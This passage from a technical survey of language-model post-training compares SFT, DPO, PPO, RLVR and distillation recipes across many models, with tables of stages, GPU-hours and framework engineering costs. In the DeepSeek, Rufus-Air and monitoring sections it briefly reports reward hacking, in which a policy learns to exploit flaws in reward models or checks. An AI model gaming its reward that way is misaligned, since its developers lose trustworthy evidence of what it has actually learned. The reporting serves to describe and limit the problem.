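The team also tested whether it could skip supervised fine-tuning (SFT). On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks conversations out of ten, the model scored 6.64 after SFT alone, 7.00 after SFT followed by DPO, and 4.76 after DPO alone, so the team kept the SFT stage. A month later, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used the same two stages for Tülu 2 and showed that DPO also worked on a model with 70 billion parameters.

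Meta's choice of DPO for Llama 3 in 2024 was more significant, because the largest model had 405 billion parameters and Meta had used PPO for Llama 2. According to its report on Llama 3, Meta preferred DPO because it needed less compute for large models and produced better results, especially in following instructions. Meta did not list avoiding a reward model as a reason, and it still trained one.

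Meta ran six rounds of training. In each round, people compared answers from recent models, and Meta trained a reward model on their choices. The latest chat model typically generated 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and Meta used the reward model to pick the best one. Meta then fine-tuned a model on the selected answers and other data, and trained it further with DPO, mainly on the newest preference pairs.

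For Llama 3, Meta dropped the value model and the PPO loop but kept the reward model and the sampling. InstructGPT's policy generated about eight answers per prompt in its entire reinforcement learning stage, fewer than Llama 3 generated per prompt for a single selection. However, Meta could generate and score the answers between training runs instead of during them.

Meta also changed the DPO loss in two ways. It left out tokens that only mark the format of a conversation, because they appear in both answers and the loss would push their probability up and down at the same time. It also added a fine-tuning term on the chosen answer, with a weight of 0.2, partly to keep that answer from losing probability, an effect that Razin, Malladi and colleagues analysed as likelihood displacement.

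### Reinforcement learning returns with automatic checks

In November 2024, Ai2's Tülu 3 kept SFT and DPO and added RLVR as a third stage. The reward in this stage came only from automatic checks, because adding a reward model's score made the results worse. Ai2 still trained a reward model, but the final recipe used it only to initialize PPO's value model, which worked best when it started from the reward model's weights.

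In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) applied the Tülu 3 recipe to Ai2's own base models and extended RLVR to several stages. For the 32-billion-parameter version, Ai2 replaced PPO with GRPO. Because GRPO has no value model, Ai2 no longer needed the reward model and could omit it.

DeepSeek went further in January 2025 with R1-Zero, an experimental model trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. DeepSeek used simple rules to reward correct answers and the right format. It avoided neural reward models because a policy can learn to exploit their errors during a long run, a problem known as reward hacking. Retraining the reward model to correct this would also have taken compute and complicated the pipeline. R1-Zero learned to reason well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages.

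The finished DeepSeek-R1 has a longer recipe, which the post-training guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) summarizes as SFT, RL, SFT, RL. The first SFT stage used a small set of carefully chosen reasoning examples. After the first RL stage, DeepSeek selected the model's best outputs and used them in the second SFT stage.

In the final stage, DeepSeek still used rules to grade reasoning, but brought back trained reward models to grade helpfulness and safety on open-ended requests. It used these preference rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training against them led to reward hacking.

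The training of Alibaba's Qwen3, released in April 2025, had much the same structure. Its largest models went through SFT on long reasoning, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, another SFT stage to combine reasoning with ordinary chat, and then general reinforcement learning. Rewards in the last stage came from rules, a language model that compared answers with a reference, and a reward model trained on human preferences.

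Qwen3's smaller models instead learned from the larger ones through on-policy distillation, in which the small model writes answers and a larger one supplies the training signal for each token. In Alibaba's comparison on the 8-billion-parameter model, distillation reached 74.4% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after 1,800 GPU-hours, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% after 17,920. The saving depends on having a larger model that has already been through the full pipeline.

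Meta changed its order of stages for Llama 4, also in April 2025. It ran light SFT, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO. Meta had found that too much SFT and DPO before reinforcement learning could constrain the model so that it explored too little. It therefore discarded more than half of its SFT data as too easy and used DPO at the end to correct remaining faults in answers. Meta didn't disclose where the rewards came from. According to the list of checkpoints in *Represented but misread* (2026), the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 8B also went through reinforcement learning before DPO, followed by a final alignment stage.

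Hugging Face's SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from July 2025, was trained without reinforcement learning. After SFT, the team used anchored preference optimisation, a variant of DPO. For reasoning prompts, a large Qwen3 model wrote the chosen answers and a very small one wrote the rejected answers, as in delta learning. The team then averaged the model's weights with those of an earlier checkpoint to recover some of its ability to handle long texts.

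Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, returned to Tülu 3's order, training both the reasoning and the chat models with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. They built the DPO pairs by delta learning and report gains from every stage of the reasoning model. Their RLVR stage also covers general chat, where a language model judges the answers because no program can check them. Ai2 also released Olmo 3 RL-Zero, a group of models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, mainly to help researchers study how pretraining data affects reinforcement learning.

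By the end of 2025, most developers who used DPO were combining it with reinforcement learning. Among these models, only SmolLM3 still replaced the whole reinforcement learning loop with a direct loss, as Zephyr had.

### Short recipes for smaller models

The recipe for Mellum 2, a coding model from JetBrains, has only one SFT stage and one RLVR stage. JetBrains ran both stages twice to produce one version that reasons before answering and one that doesn't. In the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the team explains that a program can check the answer to every training prompt, so training a reward model would only have added noise to the rewards.

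JetBrains also dropped the KL penalty, which removes the need for a reference model. GRPO needs no value model and automatic checks replace the reward model, so the policy is the only network left on the training side. By the earlier estimates, training then needs less than half as much memory as PPO and no more than DPO with stored reference log-probabilities. Generating answers still requires copies of the policy, which JetBrains ran on a separate, larger group of machines.

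Checking services replaced the reward model in both runs, each of which used about 260,000 prompts. The services included a sandbox for running code, a mathematics checker and simulated office tools that keep track of what the model has done. One service used a language model to judge free-form answers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that every prompt has an unambiguous check.

Nvidia published a short training recipe and a long one in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). Lightning, with 30 billion parameters, went through one SFT stage and one RLVR stage. Super, which has 120 billion parameters and also handles images and video, went through two SFT stages and a reinforcement learning stage that used both automatic checks and a reward model. Nvidia then trained several specialised copies further and combined them into one model in two stages.

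Super's main reinforcement learning stage ran for 120 steps of 8,192 rollouts, or about 980,000 in all, nearly four times as many as InstructGPT's. Each rollout could be up to 80,000 tokens long at first and 128,000 later, compared with about a thousand for InstructGPT. The developer considered two stages enough for Lightning, a small text model, but far too few for the larger Super. The two models differ in size and purpose, so comparing them doesn't show whether Super needed all the extra stages.

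Short training recipes also rely on the output of models trained with longer ones. Nvidia's reasoning examples for SFT came from Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which other developers trained with reinforcement learning. Zephyr had earlier used GPT-4's judgements, and SmolLM3 used answers from Qwen3. Counting only a developer's own stages therefore leaves out training that others did and paid for.

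### Judges that explain themselves

For tasks that a program cannot check, recent developers have mostly switched to generative reward models, which are language models that write out an assessment before giving a verdict. Some teams train one, while others use an existing model or the policy itself.

In *GLM-5* (2026), the Chinese company Zhipu reports combining three reward sources in its general reinforcement learning stage and describes the weaknesses of each. Rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express. Conventional reward models are fast and consistent, but the policy can more easily exploit superficial patterns in what they reward. Generative reward models are harder to exploit, but their outputs vary more. Zhipu also added answers by human experts as style examples, because training only on machine-written answers made the policy wordy and formulaic.

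DeepSeek stopped using conventional reward models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), training one for tasks without automatic checks requires a lot of human annotation. DeepSeek instead wrote rubrics (lists of criteria for judging an answer) and had the policy apply them to its own outputs. Reinforcement learning trained the policy both to answer and to judge. The company reports that this worked better and needed only a small set of human annotations.

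Moonshot AI had used a similar method in *Kimi K2* (2025). The team first fine-tuned the model on preference data so it could judge answers. During reinforcement learning, the model compared pairs of its own answers against rubrics, some written by people. According to a summary of *Kimi K2*, Moonshot also kept improving the judge with tasks whose results a program could check. These tasks give the judge some outside correction, since a judge that learns only from its own judgments could drift along with the policy.

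In both cases, the developer drops the separate reward model, as DPO does. DPO's implicit reward is a by-product of the policy's probabilities, whereas DeepSeek and Moonshot explicitly train the policy to write verdicts. They also keep the reinforcement learning loop, and the model has to generate the verdicts as additional text.

Nvidia still trains a separate reward model. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, it trained a new version of its generative reward model with a penalty for long reasoning, which made training the policy much faster. The reward model compares each of the policy's answers with a fixed answer from Google's Gemma 4, instead of comparing the policy's answers with one another.

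Nvidia had already published the weights of the previous version of its reward model with *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Other teams can use a released reward model instead of training their own. Amazon's Rufus-Air, for example, started from the base model of GLM-4.5-Air and used an existing reward model in the last of its eight stages, with no new human annotation.

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that this last stage raised the win rate on Arena-Hard v2 from 83.1% to 89.1% for difficult prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% for creative writing. The creative writing score is still below the official GLM-4.5-Air's 60.3%, but the gain is large for a task where automatic checks are of little use.

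The team deliberately put this stage last. It ordered the rewards from hardest to easiest to exploit, so the policy has less time to learn to game the easier ones. DeepSeek followed the same reasoning when it limited preference rewards to R1's last 400 steps. Developers now accept that a learned reward for open-ended answers helps for a short time but does harm if training against it continues for too long, much as over-optimisation experiments suggest.

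### Distillation becomes a stage of its own

Several of the largest recipes of 2026 end with on-policy distillation, a stage InstructGPT didn't have. Developers first train specialised copies of a model, for example for mathematics, coding or chat, and then use these copies as teachers for a single student. The student writes an answer, and the appropriate teacher computes how likely it would have been to write each token. In Nvidia's and Zhipu's versions, the advantage of token $y_t$ after the preceding text $c_t$ is

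$$\hat A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid c_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid c_t).$$

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the advantage is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.1 and the student 0.4, the advantage is $-1.39$, and training makes the token less likely. If both give it the same probability, the advantage is zero.

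The formula resembles DPO's implicit reward because both are log-ratios between two policies. The teacher replaces both a reward model and an automatic check, and one pass through it gives a separate signal for every token. The student also needed only one answer per prompt in GLM-5's distillation stage, whereas the reasoning stage used groups of 32 answers to estimate advantages.

Zhipu and DeepSeek added this distillation stage for different reasons. Zhipu trained GLM-5 in sequence for reasoning, tool use and general chat, and each stage could damage skills from earlier ones. It then used earlier checkpoints as teachers to recover those skills. DeepSeek used distillation to replace a reinforcement learning stage in which its previous model had learned all kinds of tasks together. It trained more than ten specialist models, each with its own SFT and reinforcement learning, and distilled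 them into the final DeepSeek-V4. DeepSeek compared the teacher's and student's probabilities for the entire vocabulary at each position, because estimates from a single token varied too much and often made training unstable.

According to the newsletter article *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot trained nine teachers for Kimi K3, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Kuaishou, describes five specialists in different kinds of coding work, each with its own SFT and reinforcement learning. Kuaishou's three-stage pipeline required eleven training runs.

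Distillation can also come earlier. Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for personal devices, went through distillation between SFT and reinforcement learning, with a larger model, Muse Spark, as the teacher. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) reports that this consistently gave better results than going directly from SFT to reinforcement learning.

### Counting the stages

The table below compares 17 later recipes with InstructGPT's. The last column counts training steps after pretraining, including reward model training. It excludes extra pretraining on selected data and training that only makes the finished model generate faster. Specialists trained in parallel count as one step.

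| Model | Date | SFT | Direct preference stage | Trained reward model and its use | Reinforcement learning and source of reward | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | March 2022 | Yes | No | Scores rollouts | PPO; reward model | 3 |
| Zephyr-β | Oct 2023 | Yes | DPO | None | None | 2 |
| Tülu 2 | Nov 2023 | Yes | DPO | None | None | 2 |
| Llama 3 | July 2024 | Yes | DPO | Selects answers for SFT | None | 3, in six rounds |
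| Tülu 3 | Nov 2024 | Yes | DPO | Starts the value model | PPO; checks | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | Twice | No | Scores helpfulness and safety | GRPO, twice; rules, then also reward models | 5 |
| OLMo 2 32B | March 2025 | Yes | DPO | None | GRPO; checks | 3 |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Yes | DPO, after RL | Not disclosed | Online RL; source not disclosed | At least 3 |
| Qwen3, largest models | April 2025 | Twice | No | Scores open-ended answers | Twice; checks, then also a judge and a reward model | 5 |
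| SmolLM3 | July 2025 | Yes | DPO variant | None | None | 2 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Yes | No | None; the policy is the judge | Joint stage; checks and the policy's verdicts | 2 |
| Olmo 3 Think | Nov 2025 | Yes | DPO | None | RLVR; checks, and a judge for chat | 3 |
| GLM-5 | Feb 2026 | Yes | No | Scores general answers | Three stages; rules, judges and reward models | At least 5 |
| Mellum 2 | May 2026 | Yes | No | None | GRPO; checks and a judge | 2 |
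| DeepSeek-V4 | June 2026 | Per specialist | No | None; the policy is the judge | GRPO per specialist; checks and the policy's verdicts | 3 |
| Rufus-Air | Sept 2026 | Yes | No | Existing one, for the last stage | Seven stages; checks and judges, then the reward model | 8 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | Oct 2026 | Twice | No | Generative; scores open-ended answers | Joint stage, then specialists; checks and reward model | At least 7 |
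| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Oct 2026 | Yes | No | None | RLVR; checks | 2 |

Six of the 17 recipes have fewer stages than InstructGPT's three, five have three if Llama 4 is counted as having three, and six have more. All six longer recipes use a separate reward model, and none of the six shorter ones does. Leaving out the reward model therefore goes with a shorter pipeline, but OLMo 2 32B, Olmo 3 and DeepSeek-V4 also lack one and still have three stages. OLMo 2 32B and Olmo 3 use RLVR as well as DPO, and DeepSeek-V4 uses distillation as well as reinforcement learning.

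All 17 developers kept supervised fine-tuning, and several ran it twice. Thirteen kept reinforcement learning or returned to it after DPO had shown that models could be trained without it. Only eight used a direct preference loss, and none of the six 2026 recipes in the table did, although Apertus 1.5 still uses DPO.

The number of stages also depends on how a team groups its tasks. Amazon trained reasoning, coding, instruction following and three kinds of tool use one after another, which makes six stages before the last one. Nvidia also used separate stages for different tasks before it switched to training on all of them together in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025). Merging stages this way reduces their number without removing any tasks, checks or rollouts.

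### What the recipes leave untested

The table leaves out the strongest models. Moonshot's own evaluation in *Kimi K3* (2026) ranks that model behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose developers disclose far less about their training, so their pipelines could be longer or shorter than the published ones. Open developers leave gaps too. Chang and colleagues complain that most post-training reports omit details another team would need, and they acknowledge that some of their own conclusions come from experience instead of full experiments.

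A recipe also records what a team chose, but not what would have happened otherwise. Rufus-Air's results after each stage are unusually detailed, but they compare each checkpoint only with the one before it. Reinforcement learning on reasoning raised the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 68.2% to 73.5% and lowered the score on AIME 2025 from 90.8% to 88.0%. The results can't show whether DPO or more SFT would have done better, or whether a different order would have avoided the drop on AIME.

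Nvidia compared RLVR with additional SFT for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), starting from a model trained for about three passes through the SFT data and continuing with either RLVR or more SFT, up to about five passes. RLVR matched or beat the extra SFT in every area tested. This supports keeping reinforcement learning after SFT, but the test didn't include DPO. Meta did compare DPO with PPO for Llama 3 and said DPO performed better, but it published no figures.

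The 17 recipes are also not independent. Ai2 carried Tülu 3's recipe over to OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, DeepSeek adapted the pipeline of its previous model, and Chang and colleagues inherited part of their stage order from earlier experiments. A stage can therefore spread because it worked once and nobody had a reason to remove it. The popularity of reinforcement learning with automatic checks is good evidence that developers find it worthwhile, but weaker evidence that each developer needed every stage it kept.

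## Engineering work and time to deployment in reported projects

DPO and RLVR can require very different amounts of engineering work, even though each takes up one line in a recipe, because a team also has to set up the software, try out settings and deal with failed runs. The best evidence on this comes from papers about training software and from two projects that recorded their exploratory or failed runs as well as their final ones.

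### What a team has to run

A PPO round starts in a generation engine, such as vLLM, which is software that produces many answers at once. After the trainer updates the policy, the new weights have to go back to this engine, which often stores them in a different layout. A scheduler assigns each network to GPUs and sets when it runs. Someone also has to read samples during the run to check for reward hacking.

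| Component | PPO with a reward model | RLVR with GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation engine | In every round | In every round | Outside training, to make pairs and test the model |
| Source of reward | Trained reward model | Checkers and sandboxes | None |
| Value model | Yes | No | No |
| Reference log-probabilities | For every new answer | For every new answer, unless the team drops the KL penalty | For recorded answers, in advance if the team prefers |
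| Copying weights to the generator | In every round | In every round | No |
| Scheduling | Generation, scoring by three networks, training of two | Generation, checking, training | One ordinary training job |
| Monitoring | Flaws in the reward model | Loopholes in the checks | Over-optimisation, by testing checkpoints |

DPO needs little more than an ordinary fine-tuning loop and the reference log-probabilities.

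RLVR keeps most of the engineering work that PPO requires, and replacing the reward model changes little in the rest of the program. In *HybridFlow*, the paper that introduced the training framework verl, Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) treat a code sandbox or a reward function as another remote function that the main program calls in place of the reward model. The team still has to build the checks, and a sandbox has to run many untrusted programs, some of which crash or never finish.

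### Short algorithms, long frameworks

PPO takes eight lines of code on top of verl, a framework that had about 12,000 lines in 2024. To switch to ReMax, which has no value model, a user deletes the lines for that model and adds one generation call. About 2,400 of the framework's lines only move the policy's weights between the layouts for training and generation, and another 1,900 determine which GPUs each network should use. Dropping a network therefore removes very little code, and the generation code is still needed as long as the training loop remains.

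Copying weights can be slow. A policy with 70 billion parameters has 140 GB of weights, and Sheng and colleagues cite measurements in which moving them took up to 36.4% of each round when training and generation ran on different GPUs. At that size, their own method shortened the switch between training and generation by up to 78 seconds per round compared with earlier software.

Teams using PPO must also decide which GPUs each network runs on. The four networks can be placed in 15 ways, from all four on the same GPUs to each on its own GPUs. In Sheng and colleagues' tests with networks of equal size, putting all four on the same GPUs was fastest on 16 to 64 GPUs. With 13-billion-parameter networks on 128 GPUs, it was faster to give the policy 64, the value model 32, and the reward and reference models 16 each. A team that moves to a larger cluster may therefore have to change the placement,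 although verl can search for a good one in at most half an hour.

A launch command printed in *OpenRLHF* (2024), a paper on another framework, shows some of what the user has to decide. It trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 16 A100s. The policy and the reference model share four GPUs, the value model and the reward model share another four, and four generation engines use two each, so half the GPUs only generate answers. The user sets all these numbers by hand, along with options for moving idle networks out of GPU memory.

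*OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the same framework, compares the amount of core code. OpenRLHF has 8,523 lines, Hugging Face's library TRL has 19,071 and verl has 32,325. If the two papers counted in the same way, verl's core code nearly tripled in about a year. Lines of code are a crude measure of difficulty, though, because the frameworks support different methods and users don't write this code.

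Few teams need to write the training code themselves. According to *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (2026), verl, TRL and OpenRLHF all received new code in September or October 2026, and other popular tools build on them. For example, Unsloth and ms-swift use TRL for reinforcement learning, and rLLM trains through verl. Most teams' engineering work now consists of choosing a framework, configuring it and finding out why a run failed.

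The choice of training library can affect speed as much as the choice of algorithm. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) compares verl and TRL on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On an internal task, each GPU processed 4,600 tokens per second with verl and 1,854 with TRL. On GSM8K, it processed 1,500 with verl and 730 with TRL. Hu and colleagues report that one pass of GRPO through GSM8K took 1,657 seconds with OpenRLHF and 5,189 with TRL. These two- to threefold differences are close to the factor of 3.1 between PPO and DPO in He and colleagues' comparison on four GPUs. Part of the difference between libraries arises because TRL ran both training and generation directly in PyTorch, a general machine learning library, while verl and OpenRLHF used dedicated generation engines, according to *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for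 the LLM based ASR and TTS system* (2025).

Developers' benchmarks of their own frameworks need checking. Hu and colleagues report that OpenRLHF was 1.22, 1.42 and 1.68 times as fast as verl for models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, using geometric means over four answer lengths. Recalculating those means from the step times in the same table gives 1.15, 1.18 and 1.39. OpenRLHF was still faster in all 12 comparisons, but its average advantage was smaller than reported.

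A hosted service can also run the DPO training loop. OpenAI added DPO to its fine-tuning service in December 2024 under the name preference fine-tuning. The customer uploads preference pairs and chooses a few settings, and OpenAI runs the training. The customer still has to produce the pairs and test the result. Providers often change such services, so this one may have changed or been withdrawn by late 2026.

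### Olmo 3's final runs

Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, published the GPU-hours for every stage of Olmo 3, Ai2's family of open models. Each of its two sizes comes in a Think version, which reasons at length before answering, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. These are the H100 GPU-hours for the final runs:

| Model | DPO | RLVR, training | RLVR, generation | RLVR total as a multiple of DPO |
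|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct | 225 | 472 | 3,305 | 17 |
| 32B Instruct | 775 | 2,853 | 2,853 | 7 |
| 7B Think | 286 | 4,880 | 4,880 | 34 |
| 32B Think | 661 | 27,400 | 68,500 | 145 |

For the 32-billion-parameter models, DPO took about the same time for Think and Instruct, but RLVR took 17 times as long for Think. The Think models' rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and training ran for more steps, so the trainer processed 18.7 billion tokens for 32B Think and 0.56 billion for 32B Instruct. A single ratio of RLVR time to DPO time would therefore be misleading, even within one model family.

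Ai2 trained no reward model for any of this. RLVR's extra GPU-hours come from the reinforcement learning loop, mostly from waiting for text to be generated. Even after much engineering work, generating a batch took about eight times as long as training on it, and the training GPUs were idle about 75% of the time. The improvements included running generation and training at the same time, updating the generator's weights in the middle of generation, and continuous batching, which starts a new answer as soon as an old one ends. Morrison and colleagues estimate that 54% of the generation work would have been wasted without continuous batching.

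RLVR took extra compute, but it raised scores over the DPO checkpoints by 8 to 13 points on instruction following and 5 to 6 points on difficult reasoning.

### Olmo 3's development runs

Final runs are a small part of the total. Morrison and colleagues also counted the GPU-hours for experiments, settings that the team rejected and runs that failed:

| Stage | Final runs | Development | Development share |
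|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21,293 | 278,342 | 92.9% |
| DPO | 1,947 | 65,322 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 115,142 | 1,297,488 | 91.8% |

Ai2 used about 34 GPU-hours in development for every GPU-hour in a final DPO run, and 11 for every GPU-hour in a final reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning took 59 times as many GPU-hours as DPO in the final runs alone, but 21 times as many with development included. Morrison and colleagues explain that the final DPO runs were small and the team tried many candidates. One would expect more attempts when each takes little compute, so some of the compute DPO saved went into more experiments.

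DPO still accounted for only 0.8% of Olmo 3's total GPU-hours (67,269, including development), compared with 17% for reinforcement learning. At the Olmo 3 report's price of $2 per GPU-hour, DPO cost about $135,000 and reinforcement learning about $2.8 million.

Both figures exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data, for which Ai2 used another 4.9 million GPU-hours on a supercomputer with AMD chips. Those hours went into making supervised fine-tuning examples and preference pairs and filtering RLVR prompts, but there is no breakdown by purpose, and an AMD hour isn't equivalent to an H100 hour. Still, making the preference pairs certainly took compute that the DPO line doesn't include.

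### Olmo 3's calendar

GPU-hours don't convert directly into days. Ettinger and colleagues trained 32B Think on a cluster of 1,024 H100s and recorded about 56 days between the start of pretraining and the evaluation of the finished checkpoint. Training the base model took 47 of those days, and post-training took the other nine.

Supervised fine-tuning took about two days. The team ran four learning rates in parallel for 36 hours, with 256 GPUs each, then spent 12 hours evaluating and merging the results. Trying all the learning rates for DPO took about 18 hours of running time, but cluster faults stretched this over several days, so the cluster's reliability mattered more than the algorithm's speed. The final reinforcement learning runs took about five days, including at least one lost to instability.

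The team finished the recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer before the 56 days began, so the 56 days do not include most of the development compute in the table above.

After the first release, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, which produced Olmo 3.1 Think. Most of the 95,900 GPU-hours that Morrison and colleagues list for RLVR probably come from this longer run. The ratio of training hours to generation hours is exactly two to five, which fits 64 GPUs for training and 160 for generation, or 224 in all, running for about 18 days. If the original five-day run used 224 GPUs too, it took at most about 27,000 GPU-hours, which would still be some 40 times as much as the DPO run.

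### CantoneseLLM v2 on a shared cluster

Most teams have far less hardware than Ai2. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe adapting two Qwen3 models to reason and answer in Cantonese, using a shared university cluster for post-training. One model has 8 billion parameters, and the other has 30 billion, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. Scores are averages on a benchmark of Cantonese and general knowledge.

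| Stage | 8B, GPU-hours | 8B, score afterwards | 30B, GPU-hours | 30B, score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47 | 49.0 | 107 | 61.9 |
| DPO | 14 | 59.2 | 115 | 64.2 |
| RLVR | 441 | 62.8 | 1,256 | 73.2 |
| Failed RLVR attempts | – | – | 775 | – |

The successful RLVR runs took 1,697 GPU-hours, six times the 283 for supervised fine-tuning and DPO together. With the failed attempts, the total was 2,472. (An appendix gives the earlier stages as 327 GPU-hours. The difference of 44 equals the first phase of RLVR, which the appendix seems to have counted twice.)

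DPO raised the 8B model's benchmark score by ten points in 14 GPU-hours, while RLVR added less than four points in 441 GPU-hours. For the larger model, most of the gain came from RLVR. The results differed partly because supervised fine-tuning had left the 8B model skipping its reasoning in 64.5% of answers, a formatting fault that DPO could fix quickly. The larger model skipped its reasoning in only 13.2% of answers. RLVR also taught both models to reason consistently in Cantonese, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

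Getting the loop to work on the larger model took four attempts. In the first, the team did not correct for small differences between the probabilities that the generation and training software assign to the same token. The validation reward climbed to 0.492, higher than in any later attempt, but the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, fell by 82%. A team that watched only the reward would have kept this run. In the second attempt, with the correction on, entropy still fell by 54%. The third ran out of memory after two steps. The fourth succeeded with a lower learning rate and a looser limit on how far an update could raise a token's probability. If all the attempts used 16 GPUs, as the last one did, the failures took about two days and the successful run a little over three.

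DPO training of the larger model took only 3.6 hours but needed 32 GPUs at once, because the policy, its optimiser state and the reference model didn't fit together in the memory of 16. Cheng and colleagues got 32 GPUs on a day when the cluster was unusually free, and never got as many again. RLVR ran on 16, partly because the team used LoRA for it. Computing the reference log-probabilities in advance would probably have reduced DPO's peak memory use.

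The DPO runs also looked better than they were. The smaller model ranked 98.5% of the validation pairs correctly after a seventh of the training. But the team had selected pairs whose chosen answer was the longer one, and the larger model learned to elaborate even when told to reply with a single letter. It followed that instruction 99% of the time before supervised fine-tuning, 70% afterwards, and 10% after DPO. The training statistics did not show this problem, and the team discovered it only by examining the answers.

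To make the DPO pairs, the team also generated 243,400 answers for each model and had Gemini 3.5 Flash score them, which yielded 12,204 pairs for the smaller model and 14,679 for the larger. RLVR's training runs used fewer answers, about 96,000 and 77,000, although these were longer on average. The DPO figures in the table cover only training and exclude this generation.

RLVR's checks took almost no computing time. In the first phase, on arithmetic problems, the reward calculations for 150 steps took about 11 seconds. In the main phase, generation took up 81% of each step's time for the smaller model and 87% for the larger. The checks did take human effort. For instruction following, the team reviewed 48 types of checkable instruction written for English. They kept 22, rewrote 17 to suit Chinese characters, dropped nine that only make sense for the Latin alphabet, and added 13 new ones,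 such as a test for Cantonese rhyme. They also generated about 97,000 trial answers to find problems of suitable difficulty, and discarded nearly half the problems.

### How much sooner a model could reach its users

A shorter training stage speeds up deployment less than the training figures suggest, because a team also has to collect and label data, set up software, tune, evaluate and test for safety. Switching to DPO doesn't shorten the labelling or the safety testing, which depends on what the finished model can do and who will use it.

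The largest possible saving is easy to calculate. If a stage takes $t$ days and a new method makes it $s$ times faster, the team saves

$$t\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

days, which is always less than $t$. DPO saved about ten hours in He and colleagues' comparison and about three days in Ivison and colleagues' runs on UltraFeedback. If Ai2 had stopped after DPO, it would have saved about five days, which is 9% of the 56-day schedule. For a team that started from the finished base model, the same five days would be more than half of the nine days of post-training, but the model would also lack whatever RLVR added.

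The table uses a made-up project of 60 working days to show how the time spent on other tasks makes the saving a smaller share of the total. The middle column assumes that DPO shortens only the final run. The last column assumes that DPO's simpler software also cuts set-up and tuning by two thirds.

| Task | PPO (days) | DPO, faster final run | DPO, easier set-up as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting and labelling data | 20 | 20 | 20 |
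| Set-up and tuning | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| Final training | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Evaluation | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Safety testing | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 60 | 56 | 46 |

The faster run saves 7% of the time, and even an instantaneous run would save only 8%. With easier set-up, the saving rises to 23%, so in this example the engineering matters more than the training time. It is uncertain whether tuning gets that much shorter, because Ai2 used 97% of its DPO compute on development and early users of DPO needed months to find settings that worked. A team that already has a working PPO pipeline would also save less set-up time.

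RLVR would change different rows of the table. Work on checks for the model's answers would replace preference labelling, and the final training run could take longer than PPO's if the model reasons at length.

The time saved also depends on how a team organises its work. Finishing training four days early gains nothing if the labels for the next version won't arrive for another week. But if a team trains in rounds and each round has to wait for the last, as Meta did over six rounds for Llama 3, saving four days per round would add up to 24 days.

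There are few measurements of deployment time before and after a change of method. None of the projects described here prepared the same release with both PPO and DPO and recorded when each version was ready for users. Such a test would be expensive, and the second attempt would benefit from what the team learned in the first. The estimates above are therefore based on training times and on assumptions about how long the other work takes.

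Savings figures from vendors are weak evidence because they usually cover the part of the work that the product speeds up. For example, Yao and colleagues advertise that Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat can train a 13-billion-parameter model in nine hours for under $300 on the company's Azure cloud service. According to a footnote, this covers only the reinforcement learning stage, with a single pass over 135 million tokens, half of them prompts. The figure leaves out supervised fine-tuning and reward modelling, and a buyer would also have to pay for data, failed runs and testing.
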